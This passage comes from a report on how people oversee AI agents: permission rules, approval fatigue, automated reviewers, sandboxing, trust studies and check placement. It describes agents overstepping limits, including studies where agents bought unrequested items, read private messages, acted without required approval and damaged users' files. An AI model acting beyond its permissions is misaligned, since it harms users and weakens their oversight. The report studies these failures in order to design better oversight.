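| Rule | Place the weekly grocery order on Thursdays without asking | In the request that creates the permission |
| Scope | One shop, up to €80, products she has bought before, delivery to Madrid | Beside the rule, and whenever an order would exceed it |
| Last use | Last Thursday: 23 items, €71, no substitutes | In a notice after each order, and on a page listing all permissions |
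| Withdrawal | "Skip this week", "Ask me every time" or "Stop ordering" | In each notice and on the same page |

The separate withdrawal options follow Salerno and colleagues' recommendation that users be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. Withdrawing a permission may not cancel an order the assistant has already placed, so the page should also show whether an order is on its way.

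An "always allow" button is simpler than approving each action, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such buttons silently widen what users trust an agent to do. If a user clicks "always allow purchases" on a €14 order, the permission might later cover a €900 one.

A permission can also outlast the reasons for granting it. If a model update makes the assistant more likely to overlook shrimp paste, the orders she approved under the old model are poor evidence about the next order. The assistant could go back to asking for her approval for a week or two after an update or a change to her allergy entry.

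### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval every time protects users only if they read the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would approve just as many if 97% were harmless.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

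The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own files. But this doesn't easily explain the decline during sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the beginning. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default.

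Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them, and uninformative approval requests contributed in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

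*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that the action itself may not include what the user needs to know. The woman with the allergy can't learn the ingredients of a new curry paste from the prompt "Approve this basket of 23 items?"

Yan found that setting rules in advance was not a good remedy. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, and a second decided only on those a model referred to them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

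| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides which to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable after correction. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. Users in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

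The last column overstates the difference between groups. People who chose "never" for private information did not receive those requests, so the people who did were probably more permissive. This does not explain the lower blocking rate, which includes actions that "never" rules stopped automatically. Some unrequested actions were harmless or even welcome. The agent asked 31 people in the third group whether it could phone the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them approved. No real money or messages were at risk, and people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

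### Growing autonomy: trust, habit or selection

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

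Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. This shift could reflect calibrated trust, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, but those who switch on automatic approval have to interrupt it. Switching would therefore increase interruptions even if users had become no better at spotting mistakes. Interruptions also had other causes, with 17% coming from people who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may have been giving it harder tasks as well.

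Automatic approval could rise without anyone changing their behaviour if the people who use it are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always use automatic approval while the rest never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, automatic approval has risen from 20% to 43% (15 of 35). Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent once a week to order groceries would need more than 14 years to reach 750 sessions.

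Habit and product design probably contribute too. The testers who caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated had no good reason to trust the agent more. Anthropic acknowledges that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of the change may come from people gradually changing them.

People with calibrated trust would give an agent more freedom on tasks where it is reliable and intervene more where it is not. The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although the product was also improving. Among Anthropic's outside customers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where there may be more to get wrong. Anthropic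 suggests that approving every step is less practical in long tasks.

The figures are therefore consistent with calibrated trust but do not establish it. To establish it, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and check whether the actions they allowed were right. Programming may also be a favourable case, because people can test code before using it. They can see mistakes in a grocery order when it arrives, but they may never find out what was wrong with a badly judged email to a friend.

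Automatic approval has since become a weaker sign of trust. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. When a company sets autonomy through a default, users may delegate more without trusting the agent more.

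### When the order is right but the assistant did not ask

Suppose the woman with the allergy has told her assistant to ask before every order, but it buys exactly the right food at the right price and tells her afterwards. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how people react to this kind of behaviour and introduces Proactivity-Gym, a set of simulated situations for testing agents that act without waiting for a request.

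Thirty people read four logs, each covering a simulated week, about study sessions, groceries, deliveries and workshop preparations. The agent's work was always correct, but in some logs it acted without the approval the user had required, and in others it kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead. Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at days 2, 4 and 7.

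| Agent's behaviour at two successive ratings | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Respected the user's wishes both times | +0.17 |
| Respected them, then ignored them | −1.86 |
| Ignored them, then respected them | +1.27 |
| Ignored them both times | −0.44 |

When the agent respected the user's wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again, trust ended at 3.43, one point below where it began (4.43). Participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate (4.71), but that did not restore their trust. This resembles the betting game, in which people stayed cautious after a few confident errors, except that here the agent made no errors in the work itself.

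The loss of trust may have been rational. An assistant can be reliable at choosing groceries but unreliable at asking first, and someone who has seen it ignore a rule has reason to expect it to do so again. A single rating of overall trust cannot separate these two kinds of reliability. The woman might reasonably still trust the assistant to fill a basket but withdraw its permission to pay.

People seemed more bothered when an agent acted without approval than when it asked unnecessary questions. In another part of the study, participants chose between an agent that respected the user's wishes but left something out and one that completed the work but ignored those wishes. They chose the first agent 68.3% of the time when the user required approval, but only 15.0% when the user had delegated the task. Too many questions could still damage trust. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting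 it after it asked the user again twice".

Participants were reacting to invented logs, which they read in about an hour with none of their own money at stake. Most were students, and all were familiar with language models. The study measured trust and preferences between agents, so it does not show how closely people would supervise a real agent.

Automated testing could miss when an assistant takes too much or too little initiative. In simulations, Claude Opus 5 took the amount of initiative the user wanted only 52.4% of the time, but language models acting as judges still gave it 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for how understandable it was.

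### Fewer requests in better places

Companies can reduce approval fatigue without giving up approvals. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents that asked for confirmation only at the end of a task. Seven disliked this, but one of them said checking every step would be worse than doing the work herself. When something went wrong, people usually noticed the problem, traced its cause, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The researchers then built a model that estimates how long these activities take and places checks to minimize the total time.

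Checks during a long task can reduce the work lost to an error. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, about 45% of runs will contain an error (1 − 0.98³⁰). With one check at the end, an early error could mean redoing all 30 steps. Adding checks after steps 10 and 20 would limit the loss to 10 steps, if the user catches the error at the next check.

In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. Because the main comparison was with a single check, the result is stronger evidence for adding a few well-placed checks than for removing most of a long series.

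Other evidence supports asking less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read plans more carefully, though plans may also be wrong more often. Agents can also work without asking inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage they can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, but warns that it works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

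An automated reviewer further reduces approval requests, but users may have little control over how it decides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offered no alternative to constant approvals except this kind of reviewer.

Zhou and colleagues' model minimizes time, so it could put checks in the wrong places when some mistakes do more harm than others. For groceries, the most important check comes just before payment. This check could summarize the unchanged items instead of listing them: "21 items are the same as last week. New: red curry paste, contains shrimp. Total €86, above your €80 limit." The woman would be much more likely to notice the shrimp there than in a list of 22 products.

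### Previews, activity logs and undo

A preview lets the user correct an action before it happens. An activity log helps her find out afterwards what went wrong, and undo reverses the effects as far as the action allows.

| Action | Useful preview | What she can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a calendar entry | Date and time | Delete it |
| Order groceries | New items, price and address | Cancel before the shop's deadline, then perhaps return some items |
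| Send an email | Recipient and full text | Send a correction |
| Share private information | Exactly what the recipient will see | Ask the recipient to delete it |

Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This would suit the weekly order, since the woman could ignore the countdown when nothing looked wrong. It would be less suitable for irreversible actions, because her silence may only mean that she has not looked at her phone.

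Zhou and colleagues examined nine agents and found three common ways to show past activity. Some agents list steps that link to screenshots, some have a progress bar for moving through a recording that also shows the agent's activity or reasoning, and others only replay screenshots. People in the first study usually looked for an error by going through the history from the beginning, which takes longer as the task grows.

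*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that shows an agent's multi-step data analysis as a timeline from left to right. Each line of investigation has a card that describes the plan and, later, what the agent found. Threads connect the findings to the data columns behind them, and clicking on a finding shows the supporting code and charts.

Users can also steer the agent from the timeline while it works. They can mark a finding or column to focus on or ignore, and ask for a fuller explanation of a finding. They can pause, change or stop one plan without interrupting the others. In one case study, an analyst who wanted to understand a measure in a Twitter dataset paused two plans to read them, then stopped one and let the other continue. In another, a basketball analyst told the agent to ignore two columns about the ball's position, and those columns did not appear in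 later rounds.

Twelve students then used AdaLens for 15 minutes of set tasks and 10 minutes of free exploration. They gave it an average usability score of 87.08 out of 100. During the free exploration, 11 went back to earlier findings and checked the data or evidence behind them. Two students said they still had to keep up with the agent to steer it well, and one of the case-study analysts found it easy to get lost in the middle of a long timeline.

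The evaluation shows that people could use the display and liked it. The evaluation had no comparison group, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the display helped people catch more of the agent's mistakes. Four students said that seeing the process increased their trust, confidence or sense of control, which would be a drawback if the analysis were wrong and they did not notice.

A log of grocery orders would need much less detail. For each order, it could show what was new, which permission allowed the purchase, which memories affected it and whether the shop had confirmed it. If the woman clicked on the delivery address, she could see that it came from a saved memory about a sofa delivery in Leeds. Cancelling the order would get her money back, but she would also have to correct that memory, or next Thursday's groceries would go to the same flat.
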